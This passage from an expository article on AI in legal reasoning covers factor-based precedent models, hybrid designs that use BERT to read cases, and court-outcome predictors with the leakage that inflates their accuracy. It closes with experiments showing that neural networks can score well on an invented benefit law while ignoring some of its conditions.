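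Suppose the judge in P2 wrote that the defendant won because engineers could work out the secret from the product. The rule of P2 is then "if F16, the defendant wins". P2's only plaintiff factor was F4, so the judge in effect ranked F16 above F4. N also contains F16, and its only plaintiff factor is F4. To decide for the latch firm, the court would have to rank F4 above F1 and F16 together, and so above F16 alone, which contradicts the ranking in P2. The reason model therefore requires the court to decide N for the manufacturer.

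If the judge in P2 had instead written that the defendant won because the plaintiff took no security measures, the rule would be "if F19, the defendant wins". N doesn't contain F19, so P2 would no longer bind the next court, and the latch firm would still have a chance. The facts of P2 and its winner are the same in both versions, so whether the next court has a choice depends on the reason the judge stated.

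A statistical model trained on factors and winners alone would receive identical data in both versions.

Even under a rule based on F16, the latch firm could still win. If it can prove that it took security measures, N contains both F4 and F6 for the plaintiff, and no court has ranked that pair against F16. The court could then distinguish P2, as the court in the second trust case did when the recipient had relied on the gift. P1 wouldn't force a decision for the firm either, because the plaintiff in P1 didn't have to overcome F16.

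The two models agree when the precedents are consistent with each other and the judge's stated rule includes all the winner's factors. A rule that includes fewer of those factors binds more later cases.

### Where the two models run into trouble

Somebody has to decide which factors make up the rule, and Horty doesn't say how. Bench-Capon suggests using the rationale of the case, which a reader can often find in the judgment. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues are less hopeful, because a rationale is often hard to identify and to translate into factors. Donoghue v Stevenson, the case of the snail in the ginger beer, poses the same difficulty.

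Both models also assume that another factor for one side can only help that side. Prakken gave a counterexample, which Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues retell. Henry doesn't like to jog when it is hot or when it is raining, but he does like to jog when it is both, so two reasons against jogging together become a reason for it. Bench-Capon believes CATO's factors don't behave like this, but anyone coding a new area of law has to check whether its factors do.

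Real courts also contradict one another. Prakken points out that if the precedents in a collection are already inconsistent, the reason model as he defines it requires every new case to be decided for both sides. The result model handles inconsistency better because it compares the new case with one precedent at a time. Anyone using the reason model first has to remove cases that later courts have overruled, and Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues doubt that anyone can make the collection completely consistent.

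The most practical difficulty is that precedents settle so few new cases. CATO has 13 factors for each side, so each side can have any of 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, sets of factors, and there are 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million, possible contests between them. A single precedent settles many contests, because it also covers every case that is stronger for the winner. But CATO had only 148 cases, and 67 million is probably more than courts have ever decided.

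Splitting a case into issues reduces the problem because it leaves fewer combinations of factors to consider. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues calculate that a case with only two issues, one with six factors for each side and the other with seven, has 2<sup>12</sup> + 2<sup>14</sup>, or 20,480, possible combinations. With five issues and three factors for each side on every issue, there are 5 × 2<sup>6</sup>, or 320, which is fewer than twice the number of cases in IBP's collection. They think this explains why IBP left only one case unanswered.

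Splitting a case into issues reduces the number of contests only if the issues are kept separate. IBP's formula treats a plaintiff who barely showed that the information was valuable the same as one who proved it beyond doubt. It can't represent a court that would forgive careless security because the secret was extremely valuable, and adding such trade-offs would bring back many of the contests that the split removed.

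Other researchers reduced the number of contests by linking each factor to the social purpose, or value, that it promotes. A precedent then shows which values the court preferred. AGATHA, a program that searches for the theory that best explains a set of precedents, used five values, which give at most 1,024 contests. The best version of the program got 30 of 32 trade secrets cases right. But judgments often don't mention values, so a reader can't easily check whether a court had the preference that the program attributes to it. Experiments with AGATHA also suggested that factors promote a value to different degrees. A court may prefer a large gain in a minor value to a small gain in an important one, and a simple ranking of values can't express this.

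### Every step as a yes-or-no question

Abstract dialectical frameworks take the splitting further than IBP does. Each one consists of a set of statements, links between them, and an acceptance condition for each statement. This condition determines whether the statement is true, given the truth of the statements that link to it.

For trade secrets, the statements at the bottom are the factors, which the user marks as present or absent. The statement at the top is the verdict. In between are the issues and CATO's abstract factors. One such statement might be "the parties had an express confidentiality agreement", with the condition

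*accept if the defendant agreed not to disclose (F4) and the plaintiff did not waive confidentiality (F23).*

The result helps determine the next statement up, whether there was a confidential relationship, and so on to the top of the tree. People who know the law write all the conditions in advance, so the program always reaches a verdict. A user who disagrees with the verdict can follow it down the tree to the condition or factor that produced it.

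Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues tested this on 32 cases. A framework that copied CATO's hierarchy directly got 25 right, or 78.1 per cent. It seemed to get wrong every case on which CATO had given no answer, and the researchers remark that abstaining had been wise. They then reread the decisions in the cases the framework got wrong and revised the framework. The new version got 31 right, or 96.8 per cent.

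The improvement is weak evidence of how the framework would do on new cases, because the researchers corrected it using the cases they tested it on. But the correction illustrates a practical advantage of checkable reasons. The researchers could read why a court had decided a case differently and change the framework to match. In a model that has only learned weights, a wrong answer doesn't point to any particular legal mistake.

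The method also works outside trade secrets. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon have used it to model the right to a fair trial.

### The cost of preparing cases by hand

All these programs need somebody to read each case and describe it in the program's terms. Describing HYPO's 33 cases was already a lot of work for one doctoral student. Brüninghaus and Ashley wrote in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases* that the effort of representing cases by hand was still slowing both the development of such systems and their wider availability.

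The work of analysing cases also made results harder to check. Most of the analyses behind IBP never became available to other researchers, according to Bench-Capon, so they could test AGATHA and the abstract dialectical frameworks on only 32 cases. In a test that small, one more correct or incorrect prediction changes the score by about three percentage points. IBP's 91.4 per cent, AGATHA's 93.7 and the revised framework's 96.8 therefore don't establish a ranking, especially as IBP's figure comes from the larger collection.

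The scores also don't show whether the programs help anybody. Aleven had tested CATO on law students, and Branting had asked an expert to grade GREBE's analyses, but such studies remained rare. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, calls the research "woefully deficient" in studies of what people without lawyers need from legal software, so developers know those needs only from anecdotes. He describes the traditional tools for such people as mostly web forms with simple logic behind them. These tools contain nothing like HYPO's arguments, and he thinks they are hard to verify and carry a serious risk of wrong or incomprehensible advice.

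### Who says that a factor is present?

Even if coding cases took less work, it would still be unclear how anyone knows that a factor applies. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue in *Explaining Factor Ascription* that explanations built from factors leave this out, and that it is often what the losing party cares about.

Sometimes the omission does no harm. For *Mason v. Jack Daniels*, a program in the CATO tradition can justify its verdict in steps that a lawyer can check. It can explain that the plaintiff should win because the information was a trade secret, the parties had a confidential relationship, and the defendant used improper means. If asked about the confidential relationship, it can reply that the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations, but the defendant knew it was confidential, and that in an earlier case, *Forest Labs v. Formulations*, the second point outweighed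 the first.

In *Arco Industries v. Chemcast*, a dispute about grommets, a program could explain the defendant's victory with three factors: the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders, competitors knew it, and engineers could work it out from the product. All three favour the defendant, and the explanation seems complete.

But Arco had argued that a patent covered its information. In CATO's terms, it was claiming two more factors, a unique product and an identical copy, which might have won it the case. The court rejected the claim after comparing the patent's specifications with Chemcast's grommet. The patent described a recess below the grommet's flat surface, and Chemcast's grommet had none. Arco would want to know why its patent argument failed, but the three factors don't explain that. The program's input doesn't include the recess, because somebody had already decided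 that the two factors were absent.

In *A. H. Emery v. Marcan Products*, the defendants had learned the information at issue while working for the plaintiff. They had signed no nondisclosure agreement, so they denied breaching any confidence. The court held that they knew the information was confidential and that, as employees, they owed their employer a duty of loyalty when they learned it. CATO records this as a single factor, F21, "knew the information was confidential". The program can work out what follows from F21, but the parties disputed whether F21 applied.

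Anyone using such a program before trial has to fill in that entry. Medvedeva and McBride, who surveyed research on predicting court decisions, object that such systems make users answer questions that only a judge can settle. The employees in *Emery* would have answered "no" to F21 and their former employer "yes", and the program would have given each side an analysis based on that side's answer. IBP's researchers didn't face this difficulty in their test because they were coding decided cases, where a judge had already ruled on such points. The score of 91.4 per cent therefore measures how well the program predicts the winner after somebody has correctly settled the factors.

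Despite this objection, a lawyer could still use the program by entering both answers and seeing how much depends on F21. But its explanation, like HYPO's, is faithful only to the reasoning that follows once the factors are entered. If an analyst has entered a factor wrongly, the explanation is unsound, and nothing in it will reveal the mistake.

Mumford and colleagues suggest letting users ask why a factor is present or absent. For some factors, a precedent can supply the answer. If an earlier court treated an absence of 15 months as a long stay, the program can cite that decision to explain why the factor "long stay" applies to an absence of 17 months. This works when a factor covers a range on a scale, as HYPO's dimensions did, but not for the recess in a grommet, where somebody has to compare two descriptions of a physical object.

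### Letting software read the cases

Researchers first tried to reduce hand-coding. Rissland and her student Jody Daniels built SPIRE, which needs only a small set of analysed cases. It finds the cases closest to a new problem, passes their texts to a search engine as examples of what to look for, and highlights the relevant passages in the retrieved documents. A person still has to read those passages and decide what they mean for the case.

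Brüninghaus and Ashley wanted software to do that too. Their program SMILE reads a description of the facts, sentence by sentence, and identifies which of CATO's factors are present. They trained it on texts that people had already marked up for CATO. Giving the program some information about grammar helped, as did replacing names with roles, so that "Marson hired a USM employee" becomes a sentence about a defendant and a plaintiff's employee. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009) connected SMILE to IBP, so that the combined program could predict a winner from a text.

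Bench-Capon reports that accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 70 when SMILE supplied the factors. IBP's reasoning was the same in both tests, so the loss of about 20 points came from how SMILE identified factors in the text. The texts were short summaries that used the language of the court's own decision, without the phrases that gave away the result. They were fairly easy to process, and a client's first account of a dispute would be much messier.

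Branting and colleagues also separate reading from deciding, in a two-stage design for disputes over internet domain names before the World Intellectual Property Organization. In these disputes, a trademark owner must show, among other things, that the domain name is confusingly similar to the trademark. In the first stage, separate models predict from the text whether each of 46 factual features is present, such as "the domain name contains the trademark entirely". In the second stage, another model predicts the decision from those features.

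The features are close to the facts, so someone without a lawyer can understand them. If a claim looks weak, the system can list features that would support it, so the claimant can see which facts to add. It can also illustrate a feature with passages from past cases where it was clearly present or absent. A model that predicts the winner directly from word frequencies can't give this kind of help.

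Branting and his colleagues also found a way to code fewer cases by hand. People mark up the findings in a small, representative set of decisions. Software then finds passages with similar meaning in the rest of the collection and gives them the same labels. The method requires decisions that state their findings, so it wouldn't help with courts that give few reasons.

Both SMILE and the two-stage design leave the reading to a statistical model, which may be wrong about a feature and can't produce the justification a lawyer would give. Mumford and colleagues think the missing justification may matter less for factors than for verdicts. Getting from the facts of a case to its winner takes several steps of legal reasoning, which a list of influential words doesn't reconstruct. Identifying a factor from the facts takes much less reasoning, so the sentence that most influenced the model might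 be explanation enough, though they leave this to be tested by experiment. In *Emery*, that sentence might be that the defendants learned the information at work, but the reader would still have to know that employees owe a duty of loyalty.

Their own hybrid design puts an abstract dialectical framework on top of a version of BERT, an earlier language model suited to classifying text. BERT reads the case and marks each factor as present or absent, and the framework works out the verdict. Experts write the framework, and training changes only BERT.

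The training method is unusual because it starts from the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, an algorithm works back through the framework and estimates which factors could have caused the mistake. It gives each factor two weights, one for "should have been present" and one for "should have been absent". If the weights for factor F1 are 0.1 and 0.5, the next round of training contains five times as many exercises on the absence of F1 as on its presence.

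When the verdict is right, however, the algorithm starts from zero at the top, and every weight below is zero too. Suppose the framework decides the latch dispute for the manufacturer because of F16, but the reading model missed F1, the disclosure in negotiations. The manufacturer wins with or without F1, so this method would not correct the error.

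## How do outcome predictors work, and what do their accuracy figures measure?

The hybrid designs use software to read a case, but they still apply expert-written rules to what it finds. An outcome predictor has no such rules, and its builders mainly have to choose what it learns from. They have used hand-coded legal factors, case details that have little to do with the merits, and the text of legal documents.

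### Counting the differences between cases

*Predicting judicial decisions* (1974), by Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard, is an early example. It uses the nearest neighbour rule, which finds the decided case most similar to the new one and predicts the same winner. In its simplest form, the rule measures similarity by counting the coded facts on which two cases differ.

In the latch dispute, N has factors F4, F1 and F16. It differs from P1 in two factors, F6 and F16, and from P2 in one, F19. P2 is the nearest case, and because the defendant won it, the rule predicts a win for the manufacturer. If the latch firm could prove that it took security measures, P1 would become the nearest case and the rule would predict a win for the latch firm, but in CATO neither precedent would then be more on point than the other. Simple counting treats all differences as equally important and ignores which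 side each one helps. Naive Bayes, which came within five points of Issue-Based Prediction, also starts from hand-coded factors but learns how strongly each one favors a result.

As with Issue-Based Prediction, the coder usually works from decided cases. For example, De Mulder and Combrink-Kuiters (1996) take their factors from the texts of past verdicts, but when a client wants a prediction, the client's case does not have a verdict yet.

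### Predicting the US Supreme Court from case details

A model can predict court decisions fairly well using almost nothing that a lawyer would argue. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) predicted whether the court would reverse the decision under review. They used a database in which experts have coded the court's cases back to 1791. The inputs include the sitting justices, the month of the hearing, the type of party on each side, and the court the case came from. Other inputs describe how often each justice has voted to reverse, and how far the justice's voting record is from the lower court's decision on a left-right scale. The inputs also include the subject of the dispute, but nothing about the strength of either side's case.

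The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is built from a random selection of the data and sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether the lower court's decision was left-leaning and whether the justice often votes to reverse. The model predicts each justice's vote, then combines the votes to predict the result.

The model predicted each term from 1816 to 2015 after learning only from earlier terms, and it got 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 cases right. Guessing whichever result had been more common over the previous ten years would have got 67.5 per cent right, 2.7 percentage points less. This ten-year rule had some help, because the researchers chose the length that worked nearly best in hindsight. The model recognised only half of the reversals, and its performance against simple guessing dipped under Chief Justice John Roberts,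 who took office in 2005.

Nearly all of these inputs exist before the court decides. One exception is the time between the hearing and the decision, which helps the model predict outcomes because quick decisions tend to be unanimous. The model can update this figure while a case is pending, but its final value is known only on the day of the decision. Anyone using the model on a pending case would also have to do the experts' coding themselves.

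Katz and colleagues say that an earlier model, built for the court's 2002–03 term, matched or outperformed legal experts. That model worked only for the nine justices then sitting. Both models could help someone bet on a decision or trade shares in a company being sued, but neither produces anything a lawyer could put in a brief.

### From the words of a judgment to a prediction

Text is an attractive input because nobody has to code it by hand. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used text to predict whether the court had found that a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its dataset contained 584 cases: 250 about torture and inhuman treatment (Article 3), 80 about fair trials (Article 6), and 254 about private and family life (Article 8). The court had found a violation in half of the cases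 in each group, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

They worked in four steps:

1. They divided each judgment into its sections and removed the section that announces the result.
2. They dropped very common words and counted the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words. Each text became a list of 2,000 numbers.
3. They grouped sequences that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics".
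4. They trained a support vector machine on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this ten times, so that every case was in the test set once.

A support vector machine treats each case as a point in space, with one axis for each word sequence or topic. It looks for the boundary that separates the violations from the other cases with the widest possible gap. Aletras and colleagues used a flat boundary, so the prediction comes from a simple sum:

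score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

Each *x* measures how prominent a word sequence or topic is in the text, and each *w* is the weight the model has learned for it. The constant *b* sets the position of the boundary. A positive score means "violation" and a negative score means "no violation".

The accuracy depended on which part of the judgment the model received:

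| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Topics and circumstances of the case | 79% |
| Topics alone | 78% |
| Circumstances of the case | 76% |
| All sections together | 75% |
| Procedure | 73% |
| Relevant national and international law | 73% |
| Legal arguments | 62% |

Aletras and colleagues suggest that the gap between the circumstances and the legal arguments gives some support to the legal realists, who thought that judges respond mainly to the facts. Among other caveats, they note that 360 of the 584 cases had no section of legal arguments, which seriously weakens the comparison. They explain that the section is missing when the court declares a complaint inadmissible, which counts as no violation. But only 292 of their cases ended without a violation, so inadmissibility can't account for all the missing sections.

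The score for the procedure section is more surprising. That section contains general details such as the applicant's name, the country involved and the history of the proceedings. It has very little information about whether anyone's rights were violated, yet a model given only this section came within six points of the best result.

The 79 per cent figure also covers only a small part of the court's work. In 2015, the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications at an early stage and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Most of those early rejections never appear in the public database, so a model trained on it can't predict whether a prospective applicant's case would get past that stage.

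### Why a lawyer can't use the word lists

As an explanation of the predictions, Aletras and colleagues published the topics with the largest weights. Each topic is a list of 20 words or phrases, and the researchers added the labels themselves. These are a few words from four of the lists:

| Label | Some of the words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Detention conditions (Article 3) | prison, visit, food, overcrowding | +11.70 |
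| Enforcement of judgments and reasonable time (Article 6) | court, applicant, January, February, September | +9.15 |
| Property rights and companies (Article 6) | company, property, Tula, Moscow | −9.08 |
| Migration (Article 8) | residence, Netherlands, spouse, deportation, brother | −13.50 |

Some of the lists match known patterns in the court's decisions. One list, about long prison sentences, counts against finding a violation of Article 3, and the court usually finds that such sentences are not inhuman treatment. The list containing three months of the year is harder to defend. Its label refers to judgments that a state failed to enforce within a reasonable time, but nothing in the list indicates that a judgment went unenforced or how long anyone waited.

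Suppose a man faces deportation from the Netherlands, where his wife lives. Article 8 protects family life, so his marriage is probably his best argument. But in the model, "spouse" belongs to a topic that counts against him, because that group of words was more common in cases that the state won. A topic's weight depends only on the outcomes of past cases that contained its words, whereas each of CATO's factors always favours the same side for a legal reason that a lawyer can state.

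The lists don't help her distinguish an unfavourable precedent either. Aletras and colleagues report that the model erred mainly on cases whose text resembled that of cases with the opposite result. A lawyer handling such a case has to find the one difference that matters, and the model has no means of identifying it.

The weights are a faithful explanation, since they really do produce the score. But they aren't reasons that a court could accept or reject.

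### The court writes the facts after it has decided

In machine learning, leakage means that a model's input contains information about the answer that its users wouldn't have. Aletras and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing the section that states the result. But the court that decides the case also writes the "circumstances of the case" and publishes them in the same judgment.

They acknowledged that the court might word the facts "to fit a specific preferred outcome". They used judgments because they had no access to the applications or the parties' written arguments. They gave three reasons to think any distortion was limited: the Strasbourg court mostly relies on facts that national courts have established, it has to appear neutral, and the parties usually argue about what the facts mean in law.

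Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that the facts in a judgment can't stand in for what people knew beforehand. During a case, each side revises its account in response to the other, and witnesses sometimes change their stories. Where the parties disagree, the court usually has to decide what happened. It then writes down only the facts that matter under the legal rules it has chosen to apply.

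The trust dispute shows how this can mislead a model. A court that lets the second recipient keep the land because she relied on the gift will describe the loan she took out, while a court that thinks reliance makes no difference may omit it. A model trained on such judgments would learn to associate loans with winning, partly because courts tend to mention loans when they rule for the recipient. But a recipient who asks for a prediction before the trial will mention her loan regardless of how the court will rule.

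Sometimes the text reveals the outcome more directly. Medvedeva and colleagues later repeated the Strasbourg experiment on nine articles of the Convention. They reported that the text used in 2016 still included arguments by the court that referred to the outcome. After correcting this, they got an average accuracy of 75 per cent.

### The same cases before and after judgment

The Strasbourg court's publications make it possible to measure the difference. When the court examines a complaint seriously, it often sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with a list of questions. It publishes these "communicated cases", many of them years before the judgment. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) matched these summaries with the later judgments to get two descriptions of each case. The same types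 of model were trained on each kind of description and tested on cases decided in later years.

They reported the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the cases labelled "violation" that really were violations. Recall is the share of all the real violations that the model labelled correctly. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

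F1 is low if either measure is low, so a model can't get a high score by applying the label to everything or only to the most obvious cases. The researchers calculated F1 for "violation" and for "no violation" and averaged the two scores.

One of their models was H-BERT, a version of BERT for long documents. They trained it on cases up to 2018 and tested it on 540 cases from 2019. With the facts from the judgments, it scored 0.92. With the communicated cases, its precision for "violation" was 0.72 and its recall 0.63, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The F1 for "no violation" was 0.61, so the average was 0.64. Its accuracy fell from 92 per cent with the facts from the judgments to 65 per cent with the communicated cases. Answering "violation" every time would have scored 58 per cent.

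The difference was unusually large in 2019:

| Year of judgment | H-BERT, facts from judgments | H-BERT, communicated cases | Support vector machine, facts from judgments | Support vector machine, communicated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

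Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain the results for 2020, although they checked case length, vocabulary and the mix of countries. In the other four years, H-BERT beat the simpler support vector machine by 5 to 13 points on facts taken from the court's finished judgments. On the communicated cases, where the models had to forecast the outcome, the two were never more than two points apart.

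The gap probably has other causes besides hindsight. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also draws on the government's reply, so the communicated case lacks some real information about the dispute. Its shorter length matters less. When the researchers cut the facts from the judgments to a similar length, the support vector machine did about as well as before.

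Medvedeva and colleagues also cite an American experiment by Branting's group, which predicted whether a bar association would investigate a complaint against a lawyer. The best F1 score using only the complaint's text was 0.52. It rose to 0.70 when the model also received codes that staff had assigned after reading the complaint. In assigning those codes, staff had already done part of the assessment that the model was supposed to predict.

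### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

Much of the confusion comes from the word "predict". In machine learning, a model predicts whenever it labels an example it hasn't seen before, even if the event is long past, whereas lawyers use the word for future events. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) therefore proposes three terms. Medvedeva and McBride report this proposal but think the problem also concerns what the models do and whether anyone can use them.

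*Identifying* an outcome means finding it in a text that states it, such as a full judgment, which is useful for labelling a large database. *Categorising* means sorting judgments by outcome using only the sections that don't state it, as Aletras and colleagues did. This can reveal patterns in how a court describes the cases it decides each way. *Forecasting* means predicting the result from material that existed before the decision, and it is the only one of the three that can help someone decide whether to sue or settle.

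Medvedeva and McBride applied this test to 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12, about 7 per cent, used data suitable for forecasting, and 7 of those used text. Three more may have used suitable data, but their data were private. The requirement applies only to testing, so developers may train a model on judgments if they then test it on documents from before the decision.

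Many papers in the field report scores above 90 per cent, and one reached 99 per cent for French courts. The 12 suitable papers reported between 56 and 79 per cent. Some of their results were:

| What the model used | Result |
|---|---|
| Communicated cases from the Strasbourg court | 75% accuracy, then 65–68% in a later study |
| Plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| Complaint documents | 61% accuracy |
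| Lower-court decisions in German tax appeals | F1 of 0.57 |
| Coded case details and oral argument, US Supreme Court | 74% accuracy |
| Asylum cases, with data on weather and news trends | 79% accuracy |

These scores can't be ranked against each other, because the courts differ in how often each side wins. The predictor with the highest score is also the least useful for legal advice, because it uses weather data, which can't support a legal argument.

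Inflated scores can mislead people outside the research field. Medvedeva and McBride give the example of ADELE, an academic project with a public website where anyone can enter claims in an Italian or Bulgarian VAT dispute and get a prediction. Its builders had neither trained nor tested it on claims that users write.

### Language models and retrieval

The experiments in that survey mostly used older and smaller models, so their scores don't show what current language models can do. A language model can also take in much more information than word counts. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant documents, such as statutes and earlier cases, and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then gives a verdict and an explanation based on those documents, which looks much more like legal work than a list of weighted topics does.

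The outcome can still leak into the input of these systems. *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to predict whether the Supreme Court of India had accepted an appeal. Its best accuracy on cases with a single outcome was 67.1 per cent, when it was given a summary of the case and the relevant statutes. But another language model had written the summary from the full judgment, following a prompt that asked it to include the court's ruling, and the statutes were the ones the court had cited. Neither input would have been available before the decision. When a summary does contain the ruling, the model is identifying the outcome rather than predicting it, and 67 per cent is strangely low for that task.

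The model's accuracy was 51.1 per cent when it was given only a summary of the facts, and 50.6 per cent when it was also given the statutes and precedents that the court had cited. Nigam and colleagues conclude that facts aren't enough for a reliable prediction. Their results fit at least as well with another explanation, that the model did better when its input included the court's own reasoning and ruling.

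Answers can also leak through a language model's training data. The judgments in this collection go up to April 2024 and are free to read online, and Meta released Llama 3.1 a few months later. The model may therefore have been trained on some of the decisions it was asked to predict, and it could then recall their results even when the prompt leaves them out.

COLIEE, an annual competition in legal information processing, deals with this in one task by allowing only open models released before a cutoff date. In 2026 it also included a pilot task on Japanese torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026) describe the task and their entry in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*. For each of 803 test cases, a system receives the undisputed facts and both sides' arguments, and has to predict whether the court found a tort and which arguments the judge accepted.

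The best team predicted 72.7 per cent of the results correctly, and the top F1 for identifying the accepted arguments was 68.2 per cent. Separating the parties' claims from the agreed facts is an improvement over using one narrative written by the court. However, Ngo and colleagues don't say whether the texts come from the parties' own documents or from the judgments. If a judge summarised the arguments while explaining the decision, the 72.7 per cent figure measures categorisation and is weak evidence of forecasting ability.

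Their own entry, which came third with 67.6 per cent, combines prediction with a simple form of argument. A BERT-type model estimates whether the judge would accept each claim, and another looks for pairs of claims that contradict each other. The program resolves these conflicts and picks the side with more accepted claims as the winner. This makes the verdict easy to trace, but counting claims is a poor way to decide a case, because a single good defence can defeat any number of accepted claims. The argument stage also added only half a percentage point, or about four cases.

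Another 2026 task gave systems the relevant articles of the Japanese Civil Code and had them judge whether a legal statement followed from those articles. The best team got 79 of 82 right, or 96 per cent. The task involved no disputed facts, whereas predicting a tort judgment also requires estimating which account of events the judge will believe.

### Forecasts made in advance

A client needs a prediction before the court rules, and a few predictions have been tested this way. Blue J, a company that sells software for predicting the outcome of tax disputes, published one in an American case about whether a couple ran their horse breeding and racing business for profit. It predicted, with 81 per cent confidence, that an appeal court would uphold the ruling against them. The court did so in March 2023, and *Unbridled Losses* (Alarie, Condon and Rahman, 2023) presents this as a demonstration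 of the software's predictive power.

One correct forecast is weak evidence, especially when the seller picks the example. Someone who always guesses that appeals will fail would also have been right. Checking the 81 per cent figure would require many forecasts made at about that level of confidence. If the figure is accurate, roughly four in five of them should come true. A fair count should include every forecast the company made.

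The Strasbourg court's communicated cases allow a more systematic test. A website called JURI Says uses the court's summaries of these cases to forecast pending decisions and updates its predictions regularly, so anyone can compare them with the later judgments. Medvedeva and colleagues put its accuracy at around 70 per cent. Even these forecasts come too late for someone deciding whether to apply, because the court writes each summary only after receiving the application.

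According to Medvedeva and McBride, the most dependable experiment is to collect documents from pending cases, record the predictions and wait for the courts to decide. This takes much longer than downloading old judgments, but it would also ensure that the judgments were not in a language model's training data, because they would not have been written yet.

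## Can a system decide correctly on the wrong grounds without anyone noticing?

Recording forecasts before a court rules shows how often a predictor gets the result right, but not whether it relied on the facts that the law makes decisive. To check that, a researcher has to know which facts those are, and lawyers in real disputes often disagree about them. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) avoided this problem by inventing a law, so that the decisive facts were known.

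### A benefit with six conditions

The invented law gives pensioners money to visit a husband or wife in hospital. Applicants qualify only if they

- are of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man),
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years,
- are married to the patient,
- are not absent from the United Kingdom,
- have no more than £3,000 in capital, and
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or further away if the patient is an out-patient.

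Twelve facts decide every case, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to test whether they would interfere. A program then generated 2,400 training cases. Half the applicants were eligible. The rest were split into six equal groups, one for each condition, and everyone in a group failed its condition. The program filled in their other details at random, so someone who was too young might also be unmarried and abroad.

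He trained neural networks on these cases. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted links. The facts go in at one end, each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and a number between 0 and 1 comes out, with 1 meaning "eligible". During training, software compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. He gave the networks the applicants' details and the right answers, but not the six conditions. On 2,000 new cases, networks with one, two and three hidden layers between input and output got 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent right.

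To find out what the networks had learned about age, Bench-Capon made up applicants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved applicants of almost any age, including children. Only the network with three hidden layers, which had the lowest score, had learned anything about age. It still approved people who were far too young, and it set the age thresholds for men and women fifteen years apart instead of five. All three networks approved applicants at any distance from the hospital.

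### How four conditions can pass for six

A network can score 99 per cent without using two of the six conditions because most ineligible applicants fail several at once. Bench-Capon's calculation uses the 1,200 failing cases, 200 for each condition, and assumes that these cases also fail each of the other conditions half the time.

Suppose a network has learned only the marriage condition and treats the other five as met. It catches the 200 applicants whom the program made fail on marriage. Of the remaining 1,000, half happen to be unmarried as well, so it catches 500 of them too, which makes 700. A network that has learned four conditions catches all 800 applicants in those four groups. The other 400 get past it only if they happen to meet all four conditions, and 400 × (½)<sup>4</sup> is 25. In general, a network that has learned *k* conditions misses

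200 × (6 − *k*) / 2<sup>*k*</sup>

of the failing cases. It gets all 1,200 eligible applicants right because it has no false reason to refuse them.

| Conditions learned | Failing cases caught, out of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 100% |

Learning the last two conditions adds only one percentage point to accuracy, so a network can do well in training and on an ordinary accuracy test without learning them. People whose cases depend on those conditions lose out. When Bench-Capon tested the same networks on data in which every ineligible applicant failed just one condition, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent.

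He then trained new networks on single-failure cases. The one with three hidden layers never got much above 80 per cent, but the other two scored about 98 per cent on the single-failure test. They had also learned something closer to the law. They applied the right five-year gap between women and men, but approved both fifteen years too early, women at 45 and men at 50. They treated distance in opposite ways for in-patients and out-patients, as the law requires, but the change came at about 40 miles instead of 50.

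On the original test, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25 per cent, the same as before. That test could not distinguish a network that ignored age from one that roughly applied the age rule.

To create an applicant who fails only on distance, Bench-Capon had to know already that distance was a condition. Neural networks had seemed attractive in law because they could learn from decided cases without an expert to analyse them, but training them this way requires an expert again.

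### Tests that isolate one condition

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software to see whether the networks had simply had too little data. They used training sets of 2,400 and 50,000 cases and ran everything 50 times. They also built separate tests for age and distance, in which applicants met every other condition. These are the average accuracies for networks with one hidden layer:

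| Training cases | Original test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, mixed failures | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400, single failures | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, mixed failures | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, single failures | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

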